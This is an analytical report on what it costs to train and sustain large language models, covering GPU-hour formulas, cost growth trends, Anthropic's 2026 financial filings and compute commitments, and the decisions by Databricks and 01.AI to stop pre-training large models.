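The 40% figure is probably optimistic. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 6 million GPU-hours for Apertus-70B, a dense Swiss model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.4 million, so utilization was closer to 30%, and Beam's was 21%.

Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilization for pre-training on H800s and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Across those ranges, a model like K2 would cost between $3.6 million and about $17 million, and the dense model between $140 million and $670 million. The extremes are unlikely because both assumptions would have to be off in the direction that raises the cost, or both in the direction that lowers it. Values near the middle give about $8 million for the K2-like model and $310 million for the dense one, almost twice the estimates in the worked cases.

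Reinforcement learning would add to this cost. It uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, because the model spends much of the time generating attempts one token at a time. If K2 had needed 1.7 times as many chip-hours for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, as Beam did, the total would have been about $11 million instead of $4 million.

For some models, too little information has been published to apply the formula. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists 2.1 million H100-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has 120 billion parameters but only about 5 billion active ones. At 40% utilization, that would be enough to pre-train the model on about 100 trillion tokens. It seems more likely that utilization was much lower or that a large share of the time went to reinforcement learning, but the total isn't enough to determine which.

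### Three ways to count the cost

Rental prices are only one way to estimate the cost of a run, and the largest developers often own their chips or have private deals with cloud companies. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compares three methods.

Their preferred method, amortized hardware plus energy, counts the value that the chips lose during the run. A chip is still useful afterward, but it is worth less because better ones have appeared. Cottier and colleagues assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year, based on how fast chips were improving. The cost of the hardware is then:

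hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

If a chip and its share of the servers and network are worth $50,000 and lose value at a continuous rate of 0.32 per year, dividing the yearly loss by the 8,760 hours in a year gives a cost of about $1.84 per hour of training. Cottier and colleagues then added the cost of electricity, including the power for cooling the data center.

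A training run costs much less than the chips it uses. The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million to acquire, but the run itself cost an estimated $40 million, including energy. The hardware cost is a better guide to whether a new company can afford to enter the field with its own chips, while the cost of the run better reflects what one model cost a company that will keep using its chips. At $50,000 each, the 83,000 chips needed to train the dense trillion-parameter model in six weeks would cost over $4 billion.

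The second method multiplies chip-hours by the cloud rental price, as in the worked cases. It is simpler, and the price already covers electricity and networking. But it gave costs about twice as high as the first method on average, and Cottier and colleagues expected it to overstate what frontier developers paid. It is the right method for a company that rents at public prices.

The third method estimates the full cost of developing a model, including computing for experiments, failed attempts and evaluations, as well as pay for researchers and engineers. Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3).

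| Part of the development cost | Share across the four models |
|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–64% |
| Research and development staff, including shares in the company | 29–49% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

Counting experiments made a large difference. For GPT-4, the amortized hardware cost was about $90 million over the whole of development.

The staff costs are rough estimates. Cottier and colleagues used the lists of contributors and assumed, for most of the models, that a typical person spent about 20% of their time on the project. They put typical pay at $330,000 a year, including equity. Staff made up the largest portion of the cost for Gemini Ultra, at 49%, but its paper listed 941 contributors, and Google lowers its hardware costs by making its own chips. Excluding equity, staff accounted for at most a third of the cost of any of the models.

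Even this method omits some costs, including training data and most of the data center apart from the computing cluster. It also rests on the assumption that the total computing used to develop a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of its final training run. Denain and Wu's later figures for whole companies suggest that the multiple can be much higher.

### How fast the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues used the first method to measure cost growth across 41 models, each of which ranked in the top ten for training compute when it was released. The cost of a run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on rental prices grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year, so the trend is more certain than the cost of any one model. They projected that the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

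Epoch AI currently estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, which means they double in under seven months, compared with about nine months on the older trend. The 3.5-fold figure roughly matches the yearly growth in compute divided by the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar (5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4).

The match is only approximate. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold for the growth in compute, which would put the growth in cost between 2.7-fold and 4-fold. The compute trend also starts in 2020, while the chip trend starts in 2023. Chip performance per dollar rose unevenly, staying almost flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

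The difference between 2.4 and 3.5 may not mean that costs have started growing faster, either. Cottier and colleagues included systems that were not language models, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero. Their estimate of the growth rate also rose to about 2.9 when they left out models trained on Google's own chips.

### The most expensive runs

The highest estimate in the 2024 study was $40 million, for GPT-4. Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive run since then, in Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, cost roughly ten times as much. The highest cost therefore about doubled each year on average, which is slower than either trend. Developers now disclose so little that the data may well be missing more expensive runs.

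Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model, cost about $490 million. It got the same answer using rental prices as it did by adding depreciation and electricity, but both calculations depend on uncertain estimates of how long the chips ran. Electricity was a small part of the total, between $25 million and $62 million, based on an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours at 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. Under the worked cases' assumptions, Grok 4's roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs would cost $700 million, so Epoch AI's estimate implies cheaper chips or better use of them.

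Outsiders knew more about the data center used to train GPT-4.5, also from 2025, than about the model itself. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour per GPU. Multiplying the low values gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ones gives $1.2 billion. The true cost is probably around $400 million, but the range is ninefold because outsiders know so little about the cost of a closed model.

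Some leading models have cost less. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI estimated the model's compute at between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, but it based this estimate on Anthropic's remark, so the estimate isn't independent evidence of the cost.

The largest known run, for GPT-6 Astra in 2026, has no comparable published cost estimate, but its compute allows a rough guess. Bhatia puts it at almost 10²⁷ operations, which would cost about $1.4 billion at 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. That is probably too high, because newer chips do more computation per dollar. Doubling Grok 4's $490 million for the extra compute, then dividing by 1.49 for a year of better chips, gives about $660 million. The $1 billion that Cottier and colleagues projected for the start of 2027 lies between the two estimates.

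## What does it cost a company to stay at the frontier?

Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. That is probably at least 13 times the cost of OpenAI's training run for GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run.

### Why the final run is a small part of the bill

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on inference. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of released models. The GPT-4.5 run, at around $400 million, would account for about 8% of the $5 billion.

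The proportion can be even lower at a small company. The Chinese developer Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025. Its main model from that period, GLM-4.5, has 32 billion active parameters, and Z.ai trained it on 23 trillion tokens. At 40% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, pre-training would cost about $6 million, or 3% of the total. At 15% utilization and $3 per GPU-hour, the pessimistic ends of Denain and Wu's ranges, it would cost about $25 million, or 14%. Reinforcement learning would add to both figures.

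Most of the rest pays for experiments. Researchers can't tell in advance which ideas will work, so they need compute to try many of them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this, which Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Under this formula, doubling the research staff speeds up progress by 46%, and doubling the compute speeds it up by 37%. Doubling both doubles the rate of progress. The exponents are assumptions, but it is plausible that a company that hires more researchers also has to buy more chips, because researchers can't test their ideas without compute. The same applies when AI models do some of the research, because their ideas also need testing.

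Failed runs and idle chips add to the cost, as they did for DBRX. Data can be expensive too. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors equaled about a third of its 2025 revenue. A company also has to start work on its next model while the current one is still new, so in any year it is paying for a model it can't sell yet.

### What three developers spent in 2025

The Chinese startups Z.ai and MiniMax had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026. Epoch AI used these accounts and press reports about Anthropic to compare the three companies. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

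| | Anthropic (2025) | MiniMax (first three quarters of 2025) | Z.ai (first half of 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| R&D compute per dollar of revenue | $0.91 | $2.68 | $6.78 |

R&D compute was the largest expense at Anthropic (42% of total expenses), MiniMax (45%) and Z.ai (59%), ahead of staff and inference.

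The periods differ in length, but at a yearly rate, Anthropic spent at least 11 times as much on R&D compute as either Chinese company and had more than 60 times as much revenue. It could therefore afford its research much more easily. Research costs about the same however many customers use the result, so companies with few sales find it hardest to afford.

The Anthropic column is the least certain because it relies on The Information's reporting of projections that Anthropic called "optimistic". Later figures are similar, though. TradeIdea's *The Compute Trap Behind AI Growth* (2026) gives $7.3 billion for compute and infrastructure on revenue of $4.6 billion, and Epoch AI's two compute figures add up to $6.8 billion.

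### Anthropic's accounts for 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic published an S-1, the prospectus US regulators require before a company first sells shares to the public. It added third-quarter results in November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and $17.0 billion for the third quarter, a nine-month total of $33.2 billion.

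The table below breaks this down by quarter, in billions of dollars. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.41 | $2.08 | $1.71 |
| All operating expenses | 6.4 | 10.6 | 17.5 |
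| Operating profit or loss | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter because its revenue grew much faster than its compute bill. In the third quarter it made an operating loss, as revenue rose by 47% and the compute bill by 77%. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under long-term ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Its operating margin, excluding donations and stock-based pay, was 15%, down from 19% the quarter before, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

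Headlines about the S-1 often gave a much larger loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Most of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes Anthropic had issued to raise money. The notes convert into shares, so they became more valuable as the company did. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion in cash in the same six months (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

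How much of the compute went to research is less clear. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the first half was $8.945 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Downing estimates that less than a third of this served customers (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Kahn gives $9.7 billion for research computing (*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026), but that exceeds the total for all compute, so it probably includes other research costs, such as salaries.

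Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and that spending has since grown about fourfold a year, according to Josh You of Epoch AI (*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). The cost of a single training run has grown slightly more slowly, at 3.5-fold a year.

OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year, and its revenue has grown at a similar rate. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's revenue at a yearly rate of $13 billion in August 2025 and over $40 billion a year later. When costs exceed revenue and both triple, the loss triples too. OpenAI's costs exceeded its revenue in the first half of 2025, when it had $4.3 billion in revenue and spent $6.7 billion on research and development, according to The Information.

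### Can each model pay for itself?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a company can lose more money every year even though each of its models is profitable. In a 2025 interview with John Collison, president of the payments company Stripe, he suggested thinking of each model as a separate business. The table shows a simplified example like his. Each model takes a year to train, is sold for a year and brings in twice what it cost.

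| Year | Revenue from the current model | Cost of training the next model | Result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 3 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 4, if training costs stop rising | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

The losses in the first three years come entirely from the next model costing ten times as much as the current one. More generally, suppose the current model cost C to train and earns r dollars for every dollar of that cost, after the expense of serving customers. If its successor costs g times as much, then:

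result for the year = (r − g) × C

A model that earns back its own training cost doesn't make the company profitable if the next model costs more to train. To make a profit, the company needs each model to earn more than the cost of training its successor. With training costs rising 3.5-fold a year, a company that trains one new model a year would need each to earn more than 3.5 times what it cost.

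The example leaves out the cost of inference, which can determine whether a model makes money. Anthropic reportedly had a gross margin of about 40% in 2025, so it kept 40 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers. At that margin, a model that cost $1 to train and brought in $2 would have lost money, because only 80 cents would have been left to cover the training. But Downing estimates that serving customers cost less than $3 billion in the first half of 2026, out of $16.3 billion in revenue. That implies a margin of at least 80%, which would have left at least $1.60 for the same model.

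It also matters what counts as the cost of a model, because a model can earn back the cost of its final training run and still fall far short of covering the experiments behind it. A stricter test is whether a company's earnings in one year cover everything it spent the year before. Anthropic passes this test easily. After paying for inference, it earned at least $13 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with total expenses of $9.7 billion in all of 2025. The comparison is somewhat generous because some of those earnings came from models that Anthropic finished training in 2026, but it is still good evidence that Amodei's argument holds for Anthropic.

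At the rate it was earning in the first half of 2025, Z.ai would have needed more than three years of revenue to pay for six months of R&D compute, even if inference had cost nothing. It might recover the expense through later models, depending on how fast its sales grow.

### How long does a model keep earning?

Amodei's example assumes that a model sells for a year. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to 12 months. If a model's monthly profit starts at P when it is released and halves every h months, its total profit over time is:

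total profit = P × h / ln 2

If a model's earnings halve every six months, it earns the equivalent of 8.7 months at its starting rate, so it would have to start at about $115 million a month to recover $1 billion. If they halve every 12 months, it earns the equivalent of 17.3 months and would have to start at about $58 million a month.

A company's profit may not fall as quickly as its benchmark lead. PitchBook argues that switching costs last longer than the lead, because customers build a supplier's model into their software and their employees get used to it. But individual models do not stay in service long. Databricks stopped offering both DBRX and Claude 3.7 Sonnet within about 14 months of their release. Customers who stay with a supplier generally move to its newer models, so the supplier has to keep training new ones.

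The main weakness in Amodei's argument is that the fourth-year profit in the table appears because the company stops increasing its spending on training. If its rivals keep increasing theirs, they will soon have better models, and the company's revenue will fall. It can keep earning that profit only if its competitors also slow down, or if larger models stop being worth the money.

### What happens if growth slows?

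Slower growth is a problem for frontier developers because they have to reserve data centers years in advance and can't easily cut their spending to match.

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo. That is 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, though the contracts cover up to 20 years. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) counts $213.8 billion of this that depends on another company's financing, buildings or approvals, or that one of the parties can terminate. But Tully found that about 70% of the $630 billion in contracts in the October filing were non-cancellable, so Anthropic must pay for that capacity whether or not it uses it.

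Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Kahn reports that the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June 2026. Most of its income comes from customers who pay for what they use, many of whom can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to those who commit to a minimum amount over several years.

About $70 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due within 12 months, according to the industry analyst Nick Patience. Excluding the charge for donations, its other operating expenses were about $5.6 billion in the third quarter, or about $22 billion a year at that rate. If the $70 billion is its whole compute bill and other expenses stay flat, Anthropic would need to grow its revenue to roughly $92 billion over those 12 months to break even.

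- If revenue stays at the third-quarter level, it will total $68 billion, and Anthropic will lose about $24 billion.
- If revenue grows by about 13% each quarter, Anthropic will break even.

Growth was 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, so it could slow much more before the company got into trouble. But other expenses will probably rise, and prices may fall. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. The calculation also covers only one year, and most of the commitments fall due later.

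Anthropic can reduce the risk by renting some compute under contracts that can be ended on short notice. Its two agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, and either side can start ending them in early 2027 with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic could get out quickly if demand fell, but SpaceX could also take back the chips, perhaps for its own Grok models, before the data centers meant to replace them are ready.

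Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put OpenAI's compute commitments at $750 billion in September, when Anthropic's were $517 billion.

### Where the money comes from

Investors have provided much of the money so far by buying shares. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. The company had therefore used only about $10 billion, which is little compared with what it had promised to spend. In November it raised another $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

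Cloud companies are another source of funding. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic and rent it chips, so some of their investment comes back to them as payment for computing. They also buy access to Anthropic's models and compete with the company. Anthropic has warned that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

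Partly to reduce this dependence, Anthropic has begun leasing data centers set up for its own use, under a program called Anthropic Direct. Anthropic's partners find the land and power, provide the buildings and run the sites, and the company pays rent. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. The chip designer Broadcom may provide up to $42 billion in financing, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion. Because leasing spreads the cost over several years, Anthropic could make such large plans and still spend only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026.

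Lenders provide much of the money for these leases. In June 2026, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone joined Broadcom in seeking about $35 billion to supply Anthropic with more than one gigawatt of compute, according to Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026).

That deal gives a rough idea of what a one-gigawatt data center costs. Tully puts chips and other equipment at about 80% of the cost. If the $35 billion covers everything, about $28 billion goes to equipment and $7 billion to land, buildings and power supply. If it covers only equipment, the whole center costs about $44 billion. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave a higher estimate of $50–60 billion in 2025. The price depends partly on whose chips the center uses.

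The equipment also loses value quickly. Cottier and colleagues assumed a rate of 28% a year, at which $28 billion of equipment would lose almost $8 billion of its value in the first year. Electricity costs far less. A center drawing one gigawatt all year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours, which would cost about $700 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. An owner therefore saves very little by switching off unused chips.

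### What the fall in AI shares may change

In autumn 2026, investors became less willing to fund this spending. EconoTimes cites a Reuters report that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI chips, fell more than 30% in October. Hoffman (2026) writes in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* that lenders were also growing more fearful.

Anthropic still sold its shares, though for less than many people had hoped. In late October, Tully reported that investors expected a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion and a sale of about $100 billion. Three weeks later, Anthropic priced its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which was above the range its bankers had set (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*).

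The fall is likely to matter more for companies that borrow to build data centers. Patience reports that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 15% in November. At that rate, interest on $35 billion would be about $5.3 billion a year, compared with $2.1 billion at 6%. Lenders would probably charge less for a loan backed by chips and a contract with Anthropic, but even a rate increase of a few percentage points would add hundreds of millions of dollars a year to a one-gigawatt center's costs. Builders would have to charge higher rents or give up some projects.

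Some projects are already in doubt. Patience notes that Anthropic may terminate a $34.9 billion contract with the cloud company Lambda, which missed a lease deadline. A contract with Nscale, worth up to $44.6 billion, depends on financing that Nscale has not yet found. Nvidia, which has supported companies like these, said in November that it would be "disciplined and selective" about doing so. If the new data centers are late, Anthropic may have to rent more of the expensive short-term compute that pushed it into a loss in the third quarter. It already has too little capacity for its customers. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days.

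Even so, a shortage of money probably won't stop Anthropic in the next year or two. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) uses Anthropic as a case study to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. The company's finances support this. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and with the money from the share sale it could pay the next 12 months' commitments more than three times over. By contrast, a developer in Z.ai's 2025 position, with expenses more than 11 times its revenue, has to keep persuading investors to pay for its next model.

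## Why did Databricks and 01.AI stop training large models?

Databricks and 01.AI could both afford the last large model they trained. Each company's final run took about two million GPU-hours and cost roughly $3–4 million, less than Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in an average hour of the third quarter of 2026. They stopped because of what they would have had to build next. 01.AI stopped in two steps, each for a different reason.

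### Databricks buys a company that trains models

In June 2023, Databricks agreed to buy the startup MosaicML for roughly $1.3 billion, according to the Kempner Institute (2023), a Harvard research center. Holmes reported in *How Databricks CEO Justifies Paying $1.3 Billion for a Young AI Startup* that the price was 65 times the two-year-old company's annual recurring revenue of $20 million.

MosaicML's business was helping other companies train their own models cheaply. Ghodsi told the venture capital firm a16z that this was why Databricks wanted it. Training a model from scratch takes a lot of GPUs and money, and MosaicML had already done it for large customers.

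MosaicML also trained its own models, which helped attract customers. Frankle, who co-founded the company and came to Databricks with it, said in Madrona's 2025 podcast *AI+Data in the Enterprise* that its first real success was a model it trained with Replit, a coding company. About a dozen more customers signed up after that. In May 2023 MosaicML released MPT-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. Frankle said this release brought in a lot of business, and that DBRX later did the same. A model could therefore be worth its training cost to the company even if a better one soon came out.

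### DBRX's short lead

Databricks released DBRX on March 27, 2024. The company trained it on 3,072 H100s, and the main work, from pre-training through safety testing, took three months. By the rule of thumb, pre-training took about 65 times as much compute as it had for MPT-7B less than a year earlier.

Databricks reported that DBRX averaged 74.5% on a popular set of six benchmarks, while the next-best open model it tested, Mixtral Instruct from the French company Mistral, averaged 72.7%. *DBRX*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, also rated the model the best open one in absolute terms, but judged that Mixtral was probably still the most efficient, with a third as many active parameters. DBRX was never a frontier model. It scored 73.7% on MMLU, while GPT-4, by then a year old, scored 86.4%.

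In Sequoia Capital's *Databricks Founder Ion Stoica*, the Databricks co-founder explained that the company built DBRX because businesses like models they can run on their own machines, since they worry about confidentiality and want to audit how an AI system uses their data. Howard's *Executive Overview*, a Databricks marketing article, similarly presents DBRX as a response to customers who were already adopting open models. But a good open model from another company could also have met these customers' needs.

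On April 18, 2024, 22 days after Databricks released DBRX, Meta released a better model, Llama 3. By Meta's measurements, the 70-billion-parameter version scored 82.0% on MMLU and 81.7% on HumanEval, a coding test on which DBRX had scored 70.1%. Each company tested its own model, which could account for a gap of a point or two, but these gaps are large.

Meta had also spent much more. It trained Llama 3 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 2.4 times as much compute as training DBRX. Frankle's best guess was that the original Llama 3 models cost $50 million in compute and $250 million in data annotation, which means paying people to write and grade training examples. If that is right, Meta spent 12 times as much on annotation alone as Databricks spent on its DBRX cluster. Meta then let almost anyone use the models for free.

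Even without Meta, DBRX would have lost value quickly. Databricks found that its training methods had become almost four times as efficient in ten months. One of its small MoE models nearly matched MPT-7B's score with 3.7 times less compute. If progress had continued at that pace, a competitor could have matched DBRX in early 2025 with a training run costing about $1 million.

Databricks was soon offering Meta's models alongside its own. According to its model maintenance policy, it served Llama 3 70B until July 23, 2024. Meta released Llama 3.1 the same day. Databricks retired its MPT models that August and DBRX on April 30, 2025, 13 months after DBRX's release. It recommended Llama 3.3 70B to customers running DBRX and Llama 3.1 70B to those fine-tuning it. When it launched DBRX, Databricks told readers to expect "much more to come", but it has not released a successor.

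### Did the final run really cost $4 million?

When Databricks launched DBRX, it put the training cost at $10 million (SiliconANGLE, 2024). In June 2026, Ghodsi instead gave Newcomer figures of about $20 million for the whole cluster and $4 million for the final run.

The rule of thumb gives a way to check the $4 million:

- Compute: 6 × 36 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs
- Chip time at 40% utilization: about 1.8 million GPU-hours, or 25 days on 3,072 H100s
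- Cost at $2 per GPU-hour: about $3.6 million

Ghodsi's figure is about 10% higher, which would put utilization at 36%, so it is quite believable. The next table shows how long the cluster could have been rented for each of the three published figures at $2 per GPU-hour.

| Figure | GPU-hours | Time on 3,072 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million (final run) | 2 million | 27 days |
| $10 million (advertised in 2024) | 5 million | 68 days |
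| $20 million (whole cluster) | 10 million | 136 days |

The $20 million is also believable. Databricks said the main work took three months and followed months of experiments, so it could easily have had the cluster for four and a half months. It may also have paid more than $2 per GPU-hour, because H100s were scarce in early 2024. At $3, the $20 million would have paid for almost exactly three months, but a $4 million run would then have required about 55% utilization, which is unusually high.

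The $10 million figure is harder to explain. At $2 an hour, it is more than the final run would have cost, but less than the cost of three months on the cluster, about $13 million. Databricks may have counted some of the trial runs and left out the idle time, but this is a guess.

All three figures leave out salaries, data and the purchase of MosaicML, which cost 65 times as much as the cluster. But Databricks would probably have wasted less on a second model, since it had already made many of its mistakes.

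### What Databricks does now

Databricks was changing direction well before it withdrew DBRX. At its annual conference in June 2024, less than three months after launching DBRX, it promoted a service for fine-tuning open models on a company's private data, according to Techzine's *Databricks solidifies Mosaic AI as a foundation for building AI apps*. It also introduced a gateway that lets customers switch between open and closed models from different developers without rewriting much of their software.

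By early 2025, Frankle was saying that "you don't need to pre-train anymore", because good open models were available to build on. He was talking mainly about customers, but he too could now start from somebody else's model, whereas a couple of years earlier he had needed to build one first. He compared the release of a better open model to a cloud company's introduction of a cheaper or more efficient server, which helps everyone who rents one.

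This weakened the original case for buying MosaicML. Databricks had paid for a team that could train models from scratch for customers, but according to Stoica, only a few customers did any pre-training, while many wanted to fine-tune.

The team has since concentrated on post-training. In 2025 it introduced TAO (Test-time Adaptive Optimization), which Frankle discussed in Eye on AI's *#261 Jonathan Frankle*. TAO fine-tunes a model without labeled data, so customers don't have to write correct answers. Another model scores the answers it generates, and reinforcement learning uses those scores. The KARL search model of 2026 came from the same line of research.

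Databricks therefore still trains models, but starts from ones that other developers have pre-trained. Frankle told Hiner, in *Why Databricks rejects AI lock-in*, that custom training was the best way to make Databricks' products fast and cost-effective, and that customers could use the same technology. The products include Genie, whose agents answer questions about a customer's data by writing and running queries, and Unity AI Gateway, which tracks and controls how a customer's staff and agents use models. Databricks also sells access to models from other developers, including Meta and Anthropic, so it can earn money from a model without paying to pre-train it.

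Giving up pre-training does not seem to have hurt Databricks' sales. Its revenue was running at $4.8 billion a year in December 2025, up more than 55%, according to TBPN Digest's *Databricks hits $4.8B revenue run rate with 55% growth* (2025). AI products brought in over a quarter of that, or at least $1.2 billion, although Databricks decides which products to count. The company also continues to buy compute. In *Databricks CEO on Unifying Data & AI Agents* (2026), Ghodsi listed GPUs and AI research among the uses for $5 billion the company was raising from investors.

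Ghodsi argues that language models have become a commodity, which would mean that buyers can get much the same product from many suppliers. This view is convenient for Databricks, which sells access to many developers' models, and I think it is only partly right.

Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in a single quarter shows that customers will still pay a great deal for the best models. The argument applies much better to models some way behind the frontier, such as DBRX, which was about a year behind when it was released.

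### 01.AI drops its largest model

Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, founded 01.AI in 2023 to pursue artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Within the year, investors including Alibaba's cloud unit valued the company at more than $1 billion. Its first models, called Yi, were mostly small or medium-sized and open-weight.

On May 13, 2024, 01.AI released a larger, closed model called Yi-Large. Pandaily's *01.AI Releases A Trillion Parameter Closed-Source Large Model ‘Yi-Large’* gives its size as a trillion parameters in the headline but as "billion" in the text. Both are probably wrong. The same article describes the next model, Yi-XLarge, as the trillion-parameter one, and Lee later said Yi-XLarge was the larger of the two. Yi-Large probably had 100 billion parameters or more, a number (千亿 in Chinese) that translators easily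 get wrong.

01.AI was already training Yi-XLarge, an MoE model. According to China Daily's *Artificial intelligence firm claims advances in sight*, Lee said he expected it to challenge GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet released. He also said the American giants had far more GPUs than any Chinese company, so a Chinese startup's opportunity was to train the best model it could with the fewest chips.

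By the end of June, 01.AI had given up on Yi-XLarge. Lee explained the decision the following January in an interview with the Chinese outlet LatePost, translated as Wallstreetcn's *In conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2025). Lee said the company had realized that Yi-Large was neither fast nor cheap, and chose to try to build a business that made money rather than spend more on an even larger model.

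### Yi-Lightning

01.AI then concentrated on Yi-Lightning, a faster MoE model released in October 2024. According to TMTPost's *Top LLMs in China and the U.S. Only 5 Months Apart* (2024), Lee said that pre-training took 2,000 GPUs, a month and a half, and a little over $3 million. That works out to about 2.2 million GPU-hours at roughly $1.40 each. If the chips were as fast as H100s and reached 40% utilization, the run used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, slightly more than DBRX. Without the number of active parameters and training tokens, the cost is harder to check than Databricks' figure.

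Yi-Lightning did well for a model at that price. It ranked sixth on the LMSYS leaderboard, where people choose between answers from unnamed models, ahead of the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had released five months earlier.

However, 01.AI charged only 0.99 yuan (about 14 cents) per million tokens for it, compared with 20 yuan for Yi-Large in May. At that price, the company had to sell more than 20 trillion tokens to bring in $3 million. Lee said the price included only a small profit, so recovering the cost of the run would have taken several times as many.

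Lee had dropped Yi-XLarge before the launch, but at the launch he denied rumors that Chinese startups were giving up on pre-training, and said that 01.AI would "never abandon" it. He also said that chips and funding would not be a problem for companies with enough talent and determination.

### The teams move to Alibaba

In mid-December 2024, 01.AI told its pre-training and infrastructure teams that it was reassigning them, Lee said in the KrASIA interview. By the end of the month, Alibaba Cloud had absorbed the infrastructure team, and Tongyi, Alibaba's model division, had made offers to members of the pre-training team. Lee denied that 01.AI had sold the teams. He described the change as a joint laboratory with Alibaba and said 01.AI would keep small training and infrastructure teams.

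Under this plan, Alibaba would train very large models, and 01.AI would use them as "teachers" for its own smaller models through distillation and synthetic data. Lee compared this to writing a phone app, which doesn't require building another Android first.

He gave LatePost three main reasons: only large companies could keep building very large models, the returns to scale were falling, and startups had to prove much sooner than expected that they could make money. He added that Chinese companies had limited access to chips and raised far less money than American ones. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was reportedly planning to spend $7 billion on AI in 2025, more than the leading Chinese model startups had raised combined.

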